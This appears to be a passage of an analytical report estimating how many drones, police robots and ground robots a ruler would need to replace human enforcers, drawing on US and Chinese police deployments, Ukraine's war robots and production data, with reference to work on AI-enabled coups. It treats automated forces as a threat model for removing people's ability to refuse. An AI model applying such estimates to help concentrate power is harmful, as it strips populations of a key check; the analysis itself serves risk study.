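A few battalions, or about 3,000 soldiers, can occupy a palace and a television station, but they can't control even a capital city if its people resist. Beijing has about 21 million inhabitants, so the rule of 20 would require 420,000 personnel there alone.

A ruler could use even a small robot force as a guard against mutiny while human police carried on with their jobs, and then replace the police over several years. Davidson and colleagues similarly warn that after a coup, AI systems could take over the work of strikers and eventually of the ruler's own supporters. The first few thousand robots might therefore determine who rules, but the ruler would still need people until the much larger fleet was ready. Before then, a mass refusal could bring the ruler down, though refusing would be more dangerous than it is now.

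### Do human densities apply to machines?

All of these studies counted people, and none measured how many machines could do the same work. But the 2009 American joint manual said that force density should allow for technology, so military planners already accepted that the number of people needed depends on their equipment.

Fewer machines may be enough. The densities include headquarters and support staff, and soldiers who are asleep. Armies also need extra soldiers so that each can spend time at home. Quinlivan calculated that if an army deploys a third of its units at a time on six-month tours, each soldier gets only 12 months between tours. Such an army employs three people for every one in the field. Machines don't need home leave, so a fleet would need spares only to cover charging, repairs and losses.

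On the other hand, police and soldiers also learn who has moved into a street, find people willing to inform and persuade others to stay out of trouble. This cooperation can reduce the number of enforcers needed. In foreign interventions, trying to win people's support takes a lower force density than coercing them, according to *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*. Cameras and software may collect some of the information that patrols gather now, but machines that can only threaten people would have to rely on coercion. They would also have no local ties, so people might treat them more like a foreign army than like their own police.

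The campaign in Punjab suggests that brutality doesn't remove the need for large numbers of enforcers. Human rights groups blamed the security forces there for hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, yet India still deployed about 115,000 people for a population of 20 million. But those forces were human. A ruler whose machines never refused an order could use much more violence, and the historical studies contain no such case.

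## What police drones and robots have replaced so far

The fleet formula includes the number of machines needed to do one officer's job, which we can't get from studies of human forces. Police in the United States and China already use drones and robots, so their records are the best source. So far the machines have replaced very little human labour. Chula Vista, California, had the first American drone programme of its kind. By a rough calculation, its drones save about 0.2% of the police department's working hours, and flying them probably takes more hours than that. Chinese traffic robots may replace more labour, but they do one of the simplest jobs in policing.

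### Drones sent to emergency calls

In a "drone as first responder" programme, drones wait on rooftops or in docks around a city, and a pilot sends one out when an emergency call comes in. *Drone as First Responder*, a CJTTEC brief for American police departments, describes how staff listen to incoming calls and pick the suitable ones based on the weather, the distance and the type of incident. The pilot flies the drone to the scene, and supervisors and the officers on their way there watch the video. According to CJTTEC, about 1,700 American agencies use drones, but only several dozen run a programme like this.

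Police drones often reach a call before officers do. In Brookhaven, Georgia, they flew to more than 1,700 calls in 2024, took 70 seconds on average and arrived before officers 72% of the time. Arriving early can help a great deal in an emergency, but a drone replaces an officer only if no officer has to go too. In Chula Vista, the officer flying the drone can phone the caller to ask questions and decide whether the call needs a patrol car, according to Government Technology.

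In published estimates, this works for 10% to 41% of the calls that drones fly to. The lowest estimate, in NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*, is for a six-month trial in Los Angeles. The highest is for Lakewood, Colorado, and comes from Skydio, a company that sells police drones. *Minnetonka's Drone as First Responder program responds to 413 calls* (2026), also from Skydio, gives a lower share for a suburb in Minnesota. The other figures in the table come from police departments or appear in Western City, National League of Cities' *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026) and The Fresno Bee's *Calif. Police Department Expands Drone Program to Assist Officers* (2026).

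| Programme | Calls or flights | Closed without sending an officer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, California | 20,000 from 2018 to 2024 | Almost 25% (in 2021) | Western City for the share, police for the flights |
| Schenectady, New York | 1,529 since 2025 | 33% | Police dashboard, in National League of Cities |
| Lakewood, Colorado | More than 1,500 in 26 weeks | 41% | Skydio |
| Minnetonka, Minnesota | 413 in six months | Almost 20% | Skydio |
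| Fresno, California | 275 since March 2026, with three drones | About 20% | The Fresno Bee |
| Los Angeles | 3,000 in six months | 10% | NationGraph |

None of these numbers comes from a controlled study, and the departments and the manufacturer both have reason to make the programmes look good. More importantly, staff choose which calls get a drone. A department that sends drones mainly to reports of abandoned cars will close more calls than one that sends them to fights. The percentages therefore don't measure the share of all calls a drone could handle.

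CBS 8, a local television station, looked at 8,883 Chula Vista police drone flights since January 2022 and found that only 21 had led to an arrest or citation. Two-thirds of the flights were to assist officers on calls. Western City had credited the same programme with helping in hundreds of arrests. Both claims could be true if "helping" includes filming while officers make the arrest, but then the officers still had to be there.

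San Francisco's police designed a better test, in which pilots flip a coin to decide whether a drone handles a low-priority call from an approved list (Coles, 2026, *Trial Phoenix*). They planned to run it from May to August 2026, with about 2,500 calls a month, and to compare how long calls took and how they ended. The department is evaluating its own programme, but the coin flip at least stops pilots from picking the easy calls on the list.

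### How many officer-hours a drone saves

Chula Vista has published enough for a rough calculation, though the figures come from different years.

1. Chula Vista Police Department counted 20,000 drone missions between 2018 and 2024, or about 3,300 a year.
2. If drones close 25% of these calls without an officer, that is about 830 calls a year.
3. Western City notes that most agencies send at least two officers to high-priority calls. Suppose that each would have spent half an hour on the call, including the drive. Each closed call then saves one officer-hour, and the programme saves 830 a year.
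4. The department has 46 drones, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista’s Drone Program*. That works out at 18 officer-hours per drone per year.
5. COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports local police, gives Chula Vista 270 sworn officers. At Dolly's figure of about 1,600 hours on duty per officer, they work 432,000 hours a year, so the drones save about 0.2% of the total.

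The 830 hours saved are about half of one officer's working year. The half-hour in step 3 is a guess, but even if each officer would have spent two hours on the call, the drones would save less than 1% of the department's time. The figure per drone is too low if many of the 46 drones are spares or do other work. If only ten fly to emergency calls, each saves 83 hours a year.

The time spent piloting drones could easily cancel out the time they save. Chula Vista's drone pilots are police officers, and staffing one pilot's seat for ten hours a day takes 3,650 hours a year, more than four times what the drones save. Early on, the program took less time away from patrol because the pilots were officers on light duty, who couldn't have patrolled anyway. Brookhaven, which has 93 full-time officers, stations pilots on the roof at its two launch sites. In Miami Beach, pilots still fly most missions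 by hand, although the department is testing drones that launch on their own when an officer calls for backup.

Software could replace most of the pilots, and the drones would then save much more labor. Schenectady's drones average 14 minutes in the air per call. A drone that needed another half-hour to recharge could fly about 32 missions a day, or 11,700 a year. If it closed a quarter of them, it would save 2,900 officer-hours, nearly the working time of two officers. But at that rate, one drone could fly three times as many missions as Chula Vista's whole program does. The number of calls that a flying camera can settle limits the saving, so buying more drones wouldn't increase it much.

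Even in unlimited numbers, drones seem able to replace only a small share of police work. In Portland, only about 39% of sworn members are patrol officers who answer calls. If drones closed a quarter of all emergency calls there, and not just a quarter of the ones staff picked for them, they would save at most a tenth of the sworn members' time. Drones are also sent to calls that someone usually has to go inside and deal with. In Chula Vista, nearly 12% of drone flights are to disturbances involving a person, 6% to mental health evaluations and 5% to domestic violence, according to Government Technology.

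### Patrol and traffic robots in China

Chinese police have tried a wider range of machines. The best-documented are the traffic robots in Hangzhou, which have a humanoid upper body on a four-wheeled base. The city put 15 of them on duty on 1 May 2026. According to People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), they make the standard hand signals in time with the traffic lights, give directions to pedestrians and warn riders who have no helmet or have crossed the stop line. If someone ignores three warnings, the robot sends the evidence to a police centre.

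The manufacturer, SUPCON, had nearly 50 of these robots in about eight cities by August and expected almost 200 by the end of the year, according to CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters story. SUPCON says the Hangzhou robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and helped cut some offences by over 40%. Reuters could not verify this, and the city's traffic police did not reply to its questions.

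It is unclear how many hours the robots work. SUPCON says they operate from 7 am to 6 pm without remote control. People's Daily reported in June that they averaged one warning every 1 minute and 43 seconds while on duty. At that rate, 170,000 warnings would take about 4,900 hours, or only three hours per robot per day from May to August. The robots may have given fewer warnings per hour later on, as riders learned to wear helmets, or they may have been switched off for much of the day. SUPCON concedes that rain, strong sunlight and extreme temperatures can affect their sensors.

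Some of these robots work next to a person. At one Hangzhou junction, a police officer directed traffic on one side and the robot on the other, so the junction still needed an officer. A humanoid at a Shenzhen junction is a better example of replacement, because it manages traffic with no police on site, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026). The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026) describes two more, which serve as auxiliary police. Auxiliaries seem the right comparison, because many human auxiliaries also direct traffic.

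In many places, people also still accompany patrol robots. EyeShenzhen's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025) reports that a humanoid 1.38 metres tall walked beside a police officer outside a Shenzhen shopping centre in February 2025. The Beijing government's *Robot Dogs Quadruple Efficiency in Road Patrols!* (2025) lists 18 driverless patrol vehicles and two robot dogs in one district of the city, alongside 15 crewed patrol cars.

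The machine that comes closest to using force on its own is a robot dog made by the Chinese company Nexwise. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) reports that the dog fires a net at a person who raises a knife, and that Nexwise has trained it to respond to more than 200 scenarios without instructions. Nexwise has sold it to 30 cities in nine provinces, and police used it at China's National Games in 2025. Tay saw the dog demonstrated at a trade fair, during a visit organised by a Chinese public diplomacy association. A city might have bought only one dog, so the number of cities is a poor guide to the number of dogs.

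Police drones are more common, but they also take staff. The Hong Kong Police Force's *Pilot Scheme for 'Operational Deployment of Drones'* combines automated patrols from docks with flights by police pilots, and limits routine patrols to public areas. The local reporter Wang Ziwei wrote that police drones in Zigong, a city in Sichuan, flew more than 400 sorties during a lantern festival in 2025. They spent about 133 hours in the air, roughly as long as one American officer works in a month. Zigong's police had trained 44 licensed pilots since 2022.

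### Replacement ratios for single tasks

These deployments allow a few estimates of the replacement ratio, all for narrow tasks. The estimates assume that an officer is on duty for 1,600 hours a year, an American figure that may be too low for China.

| Task | Assumption | Machines per officer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Answering emergency calls | 46 Chula Vista drones save 830 hours a year | About 90 |
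| Answering emergency calls | One drone flies 32 missions a day and closes a quarter | 0.5 |
| Directing traffic | One robot works 11 hours every day | 0.4 |
| Directing traffic | One robot works three hours every day | 1.5 |
| Patrolling streets and checking suspects | One robot does ten officers' work | 0.1 |

The last row is based on a study from China's top police academy, which Chen describes in *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources tenfold, study finds*. Using data from Hangzhou, the study found that a typical robot could patrol 80 kilometres of streets and check more than 200 suspects a day, over ten times an officer's average workload. The Chinese government funded the study to assess demand for police robots. A wheeled machine probably does cover more ground than a person on foot, but distance and identity checks are a poor measure of policing because they leave out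 work such as spending an hour settling a quarrel.

Estimates for drones answering calls differ by a factor of about 180, depending on how heavily the drones are used. Taking a ratio from today's programmes is therefore risky, because most of their machines are idle most of the time. Assuming constant use is also risky. An officer can direct traffic in the morning, take a burglary report at noon and break up a fight at night, but a specialised fleet would need a different machine for each job, and each would sit idle while the others worked. A humanoid robot that could do all of these jobs would avoid the problem, but no police force has one.

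All these ratios also leave out the people who run and repair the machines. Those crews are easier to count in armies, which have used far more machines.

### Work that still takes a person

None of the deployed machines makes an arrest, holds a prisoner or takes a witness statement alone. Hangzhou's robots have no power to arrest, and Popa (2026) notes in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that enforcement stays with human officers. The net-firing dog could pin someone down, but a person would still have to take away the knife, cut the net, handcuff the suspect and drive them to the station. The machines also don't search homes, guard cells or testify in court. Unlike the other tasks, interviewing may not need a robot body. Chula Vista's pilots already question callers by phone, and a chatbot might be able to do some of that.

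American patrol robots have also played only a minor role. In a Lawfare article, *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025) mentions two robot dogs in New York and a cone-shaped, 400-pound (about 180 kg) patrol robot with cameras and 16 microphones. New York had already retired the cone-shaped robot in early 2024, after a few months' trial in the Times Square subway station, where police officers had to accompany it. Tokson says about a dozen other departments use the same model. The Chinese patrol robots he describes also mostly do surveillance. When one recognises a wanted person, it follows the suspect until the police arrive.

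TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots* describes an imagined scenario from China's People's Armed Police in which a squad made up only of machines puts down a protest. Drones pick out the agitators by analysing their behaviour. Armoured vehicles and robot dogs fence in the crowd and separate it from its leaders, whom the machines catch with nets and tasers. The authorities have cut off the internet, so the remaining protesters, without leaders or a way to communicate, go home. An AI system commands the squad, but a human at a distance still decides whom to arrest.

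The TechRadar article describes only a theoretical scenario, though its headline has China "arming" riot police with such squads. It names no author or publication from the People's Armed Police, so it is hard to judge whether the scenario is official doctrine or one officer's essay. It also gives no number of machines per protester, so it is no basis for estimating the size of a fleet. The scenario depends on the crowd giving up once its leaders are gone, but the crowd might instead scatter into many small groups, which would take more machines to follow.

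If police operated as the scenario describes, the remote human could still refuse to approve an arrest. But one person could approve hundreds of arrests a day, so a ruler would need only a few people willing to do so.

### Whether surveillance can replace patrols

Machines that only watch could still reduce the number of enforcers needed, either by helping police go straight to the right place or by frightening people out of protesting. Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI surveillance can make the Chinese Communist Party less reliant on human officers. Police in Chinese cities increasingly sit in command centres, where software sorts the data from cameras and drones, and language models are taking over some of the coordination of units. Weber also expects robots to move from supporting officers to arresting dissidents themselves. But Weber thinks the technology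 has limits because people are inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials blunder and cause hardship.

Tokson goes further and, like Davidson and colleagues, argues that a largely automated police force would need far fewer people than a traditional one, and at the extreme only the person in control. The argument doesn't depend on today's machines being good enough, and deployments so far neither confirm nor refute it. Tokson also cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. If that holds up, a ruler would need fewer riot police as well as fewer patrols.

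There is little sign so far that technology has reduced the number of police. Tay cites a report that China's annual spending on information technology for public security rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025. Yet the usual estimate of the number of regular police did not change. This is weak evidence, because the estimate may be out of date and the same number of police may now be doing more work.

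Xinjiang is a stronger counterexample, because it has both intrusive surveillance and unusually dense policing. Tokson describes checkpoints there with facial recognition cameras and phone apps that alert the police to Quran verses. Officers then have to question or detain the people flagged. A government that wants to punish more people may therefore need more enforcers after it installs the cameras, while one that only wants to deter protest might need fewer.

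Weber's limit also affects how large a robot fleet must be. Even if surveillance prevented nine protests out of ten, the fleet would still have to be large enough to handle the tenth.

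## What uncrewed weapons and vehicles have replaced in war

Ukraine's army uses far more ground robots than any police force, mostly to carry supplies. The robots completed more than 31,000 missions in October 2026. By a rough calculation, they did the work of 1,000 to 10,000 soldiers, at most about 1% of Ukraine's armed forces. They have probably saved many lives by doing some of the war's most dangerous jobs. But they still need crews and mechanics, and an army at war loses machines so quickly that the speed at which factories replace them can matter more than the size of its fleet.

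### Flying drones

Ukraine does much of its fighting with small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset and usually crashes into the target. President Volodymyr Zelensky said almost 820,000 drone hits were confirmed on video in 2025. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) estimated that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their target, so 820,000 hits would take between two and four million FPV drones. The real number is probably lower, because some of the hits came from bomber drones, which can be reused.

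Most of these drones are cheap. Between January and late April 2026, Ukrainian front-line units received more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and electronic-warfare devices through a digital ordering system, for about $330 million in total, according to Military Times (2026). That is an average of about $1,800 each.

An FPV drone that explodes on impact replaces an artillery shell, not a soldier, so we can't use the number of drones per soldier to estimate the size of a robot army. However, these drones have created work for other robots. They hit so many vehicles near the front that trucks and ambulances can no longer drive there (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Soldiers can either carry supplies in on foot or send a robot.

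### Ground robots and the plan for 25,000

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, so the number doubled about every four and a half months. At least until May, the growth came from more units using robots. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026) reports that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. That works out at 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, or about two a day. Better record-keeping may also explain part of the rise, because units earn points for each successful mission they log and can exchange them for equipment.

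Few of these robots fight. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports only dozens of assaults by robots with gun turrets. The manufacturer Tencore has delivered more than 4,000 robots to the army, and one of its founders said that a "very small number" have combat roles (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). The ministry's figures for January to August can't show what share of all missions was combat, because the roughly 112,000 missions they cover were all supply or evacuation (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026*).

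In April 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that the country would contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, more than twice the total for 2025. By 20 July the ministry had contracts for just over 22,000, or 88% of the plan, according to the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua. The ministry had wanted to send 15,000 robots to the front in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military to receive 15,000 robots in 2025*, but the later comparisons imply that it contracted only 11,000 or 12,000. Brigades also buy robots themselves, so the number that reached the front may have been higher.

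It is much less clear how many of the 25,000 robots arrived. In July the ministry said that combat units had received "thousands", but its only exact figure was 2,069, or 8% of the plan, for robots that units had ordered through an online platform. Viktor Pavlov, an officer in a robot battalion, told RBC-Ukraine at the end of July that a tax problem had held up the state contracts until April, and that the first central deliveries would not come before the end of the summer. In the meantime, units were buying robots with help from charities. The ministry's and Pavlov's accounts could both be true if most of the "thousands" were robots that units had chosen themselves or that the state had ordered in 2025.

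### How much soldiers' work the robots do

The number of soldiers a robot replaces depends on how the job would otherwise have been done. Zelensky counted one soldier spared for each mission. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots moved more than 200 tonnes of supplies in one month, as much as 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. At that load per soldier, a robot that carries 200 kilograms saves ten trips on foot. Without a robot, evacuating one wounded soldier can take a medic and two stretcher-bearers.

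So one mission might replace between one and ten soldiers' trips. Ukraine's robots made about 1,000 successful trips a day in October. If a soldier could make one trip a day, the robots did the work of 1,000 to 10,000 people, in armed forces of more than 800,000. The upper figure overstates the labor saved, because some of the robots replaced trucks rather than soldiers on foot. Before drones made the roads so deadly, one driver with a truck could have carried many of those loads.

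The effect on infantry numbers is even less certain. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, has forecast that units that make good use of robots could need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually 80% fewer. War on the Rocks also gives a figure of up to 30%, but it comes from a 2024 model by Ukraine's General Staff and refers to casualties, not to the number of soldiers needed. Even a measured fall in infantry would be hard to interpret, since Ukraine turned to robots partly because it was short of soldiers, as The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026) notes.

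Robots have sometimes fought without infantry beside them. In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian unit took a fortified position with only drones and ground robots. Later that year, one robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days. But when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines in autumn 2026, Russian drones beat them back (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

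Most analysts doubt that such machines can replace infantry soon. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, told Asia Times that armies will always need infantry to occupy and control terrain. Robert Tollast, in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, expects ground drones to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry. Sources also disagree about the aim. Ihor Shmyryov, head of ground robots at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, wants to replace front-line infantry as far as possible, while the Modern War Institute writes that replacing soldiers is not the goal.

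### Why uncrewed machines still need people

Most Ukrainian ground robots are remote-controlled "avatars", as UNITED24 Media puts it, and an operator steers them and makes the main decisions.

Crew sizes vary by unit. An FPV drone team usually has two to four people, including a pilot, someone to fit the explosives and often a navigator who watches the target through another drone. A ground robot needs an operator, people to load and repair it, and often a drone pilot to scout the route, so two to four people is a reasonable guess for its crew too.

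These crew sizes are per machine in use, not per machine bought. A team of three that launches ten FPV drones a day uses 300 a month, so Ukraine can use millions of drones without millions of pilots. A robot that patrolled streets around the clock, however, might need two people at the controls at all times. If it takes five employees to keep one post filled, that robot would replace five police officers but need ten operators.

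Large aircraft need many more people. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one patrol of Predator drones in the air around the clock. A patrol usually has four aircraft, so that is 42 people per aircraft. The Air Force aimed for ten pilots per patrol, according to a 2014 GAO report. Adding ten sensor operators, who control the cameras, brings the flight crew to 20, or about 12% of the total. The others include mechanics, weapons loaders, communications staff and analysts who study the video.

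More autonomy would remove the pilots first. If one person could supervise ten patrol robots, five people could watch all ten day and night, in place of 50 police officers. Software could also do much of the video analysis. Some Ukrainian machines already need less human control. In June 2026 the 3rd Army Corps unveiled an air-defence robot that can find, track and fire at targets on its own, according to Asia Times.

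Robots would still need people for repair, loading and transport, which can take a lot of labour. The robot that held a position for 45 days needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, or about 22 visits to the mechanics. Better software alone would not have stopped the gun from running out of ammunition. Even a ruler with fully autonomous robots would depend on the people who repair and reload them, and those people could refuse. Robots might eventually do this work too, but they would have to be able to replace mechanics as well as soldiers.

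Ukraine's ground robots are harder to repair than they need to be because its army has about 550 models from 270 manufacturers (Griessel 2026, *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*). If the 25,000 planned robots were spread evenly over those models, there would be only about 45 of each. An officer quoted by Griessel complains that even the nuts, bolts and power connectors differ. A government that built one large fleet could choose a few models that share parts, so it would probably need fewer mechanics than Ukraine's experience suggests.

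RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that remote operation does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. War on the Rocks similarly says that the robots still need people, but fewer in the most dangerous area. This greatly benefits the soldiers but does little to reduce a ruler's dependence on them.

### What published forecasts imply

In 2018 Mick Ryan, then a major general in the Australian army, forecast that by 2030 a battlegroup of about 1,200 soldiers might need as few as 250–300, along with several thousand robotic systems (quoted in Layton, *Our New Model Robot Armies*). The battlegroup would then have 900–950 fewer soldiers. If "several thousand" means at least 3,000, it would gain more than three machines for each soldier it lost. With 5,000 machines, the ratio would be between five and six.

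Ryan's ratio could be too high or too low for a country's whole army. The machines would presumably let the battlegroup do more than it does now, so some of them would be additions rather than replacements. But many of the people who support a battlegroup aren't part of it. Layton expects robot armies to need many skilled technicians, so jobs could shift from combat to technical work rather than disappear.

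Mark Milley, formerly the highest-ranking American officer, predicted in 2024 that robots and other smart machines would make up to a third of the US military within 10 to 15 years. Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* doesn't specify what the third is a share of. If it is a third of all soldiers and robots combined, two extreme cases are possible with today's 1.3 million active-duty personnel.

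| Forecast | Soldiers removed | Machines | Machines per soldier removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan, "several thousand" taken as 3,000 | 900–950 | 3,000 | 3.2–3.3 |
| Ryan, "several thousand" taken as 5,000 | 900–950 | 5,000 | 5.3–5.6 |
| Milley, if the combined total stays at 1.3 million | 433,000 | 433,000 | 1 |
| Milley, if no soldiers leave | 0 | 650,000 | No replacement |

Milley expected the number of soldiers to fall somewhat, which would put the ratio above one. If the one-third share refers to equipment or spending instead, the forecast implies no ratio. Ryan's figures are more useful for estimating m, the number of working machines needed to do one soldier's job, but they are one officer's judgement, not test results.

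### When losses matter more than fleet size

Ukrainian drones hit between 215 and 511 Russian ground robots a month from January to August 2026, averaging about 356, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). By late November the total for the year was over 4,000. Yet the General Staff's separate tally was only 3,213 since 2022, according to *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026). Perhaps the General Staff counts only destroyed robots, while the higher total includes damaged ones that Russia could repair. Neither count can be converted into a loss rate without knowing the size of the Russian fleet.

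By one rough estimate, a Ukrainian supply robot survives seven or eight missions. At eight missions each, Ukraine would have lost about 3,900 robots on October's missions. At that pace it would lose 47,000 a year, nearly as many as the 50,000 it planned to make in 2026. The estimate may be too pessimistic, since the Lowy Institute describes a unit that used one robot for 18 trips in a month. At 18 missions per robot, the losses would be about 1,700 a month.

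These losses depend on how many missions the robots carry out, not on how many robots the army owns. Suppose two armies each lose 3,900 robots a month. One starts with 20,000 robots and makes 1,000 a month, while the other starts with 5,000 and makes 4,000 a month. The larger fleet shrinks by 2,900 a month and the smaller one grows by 100, so after five months each army has 5,500 robots. In the seventh month the first army uses up its stock. After that, its production can replace only about a quarter of the robots it would lose if it kept up its old pace of missions.

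The replacement ratio for Ukraine's supply robots is much higher once these losses are included. At 18 trips a month each, about 1,700 working robots could make all of October's trips. If they did the work of 10,000 soldiers, that would be only 0.17 robots per soldier. But if each robot lasted eight missions, the army would also need almost five new robots a year for each soldier replaced. If the robots did the work of only 1,000 soldiers, it would need 47 new robots a year for each one.

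Failed missions add to the cost. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions, Russian drones and rough ground stop robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. The army may therefore lose several robots for each one that arrives. Yuliia Trybushna of the robot maker NUMO Robotics told Asia Times that it is better to lose four machines than one soldier. Commanders who agree will accept heavy robot losses, so a robot army may lose more machines than a human army would lose people.

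Trybushna estimates that replacing the soldiers in most of Ukraine's front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year, three or four times the country's planned output for 2026. The front is about 1,200 kilometres long, so that is 10 to 14 new robots per kilometre every month. If 100,000 soldiers hold those positions, a number chosen only for illustration, replacing each soldier would take 1.5 to 2 robots a year for as long as the war lasted. As a manufacturer, Trybushna has an interest in large orders, but the estimate does not seem excessive given the likely losses.

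### Why these figures may not fit the control of civilians

Police robots would last much longer than robots at the front. A crowd can tip a robot over or set it on fire, but crowds have no artillery and few people in them can fly an attack drone. Most supply robots in Ukraine do a job that police don't have, because officers can usually drive to work on open roads. A government would also find it easier to stay connected to its robots at home, because police could use the country's own mobile networks, while Ukrainian crews have to work around jamming with satellite links, radio backups and airborne relays. These advantages could disappear if a revolt turned into a civil war, because small attack drones are cheap enough for rebels to buy or build.

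An army can hold an empty field by destroying whatever moves across it, and drones are very good at this. Police work is harder because a ruler usually wants the streets open and most people alive and at work. Police have to pick one person out of a crowd, search a building or stay on a street corner for weeks. That is closer to occupying territory, which Barros and Tollast think robots do badly. The Lowy Institute also lists clearing urban buildings among the tasks that still need soldiers. A ratio from Ukraine's supply runs or drone strikes could therefore greatly understate the number of machines needed for police work.

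Machines can make some people obey, though. In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman, and Fedorov credits uncrewed systems with more than 100 surrenders that winter. An armed robot might make a suspect walk to a police van with no officer nearby. But those soldiers had good reason to think they would die if they stayed. A ruler with a small fleet could get the same obedience only by convincing people that the robots would shoot, and a large crowd might still bet that the robots had too little ammunition to stop everyone.

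## How many cars, drones and robots are made now

How long it takes to build a robot force depends on how many machines factories make at the start, which is Q in the build-time formula. Factories made about 16 million drones in 2025. Manufacturers will probably ship only around 54,000 humanoids in 2026, nearly all of them Chinese, and most will go to shows, laboratories and classrooms. A government starting today could buy plenty of machines that watch people but very few that might be able to detain anyone.

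### Annual output by type of machine

The most useful figures come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), by Denain and Rivière for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates how many robots of five types were made in 2025, and how fast output of each type grew from 2022 to 2025. The table adds motor vehicles, using round industry figures for 2024.

| Machine | Annual output | Doubling time | What most of them are |
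|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 92 million (2024) | Little growth since the late 2010s | Passenger cars |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million (2025) | 3.5 years | Vacuum cleaners |
| Drones | 16 million (2025) | 2.7 years | Small aircraft with cameras |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 (2025) | 8 years | Factory machines fixed in place |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 (2025) | 10 months | Small robot dogs |
| Humanoids | 16,000 (2025), about 54,000 (2026) | 6 months | Research and show models |

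The doubling time for humanoids is the least reliable, because it is much easier to double output from a few hundred machines than from half a million. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds more, since customers already buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Unitree, a Chinese company, has about 40% of that market, and the cheapest models cost around $1,600.

Car production shows how much complex machinery a country can build. China makes about 31 million motor vehicles a year, the United States 10.5 million and Russia about 1 million. If they could make robots at the same rate, China and the United States would each need four to six weeks to build one for every member of their internal security forces. Russia would need a little over a year. No country can build robots that fast now, but Denain and Rivière point out that assembling a humanoid is more like assembling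 a car than like most other factory work.

National figures for drones are less complete. The Chinese company DJI sells most of the world's civilian drones. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones the year before, or roughly a tenth of world output. Many were presumably cheap, single-use attack drones. The United States probably makes fewer. Robot statistics can leave out drones because the leading international robotics association doesn't count them or self-driving cars as robots, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University.

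### Why the counts of humanoids disagree

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids there are. Estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 to more than 20,000. The lower figure is from the research firm Omdia, as reported by CGTN (2026), and the higher is from Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026). For the first half of 2026, the highest count is more than twice the lowest.

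| Who counted | Shipped, January–June 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | Nearly 6,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 | About 11,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – | – | – |
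| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000, China only | – | – | – |

The top three rows come from market research firms, and the bottom two from Chinese industry bodies. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) breaks down the lowest count, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* gives the second. Koetsier (2026) summarises the IDC data in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports the Alliance's claim. In *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, Tao and Zhang (2026) attribute the figure of 40,000 to the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100.

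The Committee has not disclosed how it counted (Liao Yifan, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). One possible reason for the gap is that some counts cover robots built and others cover robots shipped or sold. But Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, so its highest count is only about 10% above its lowest.

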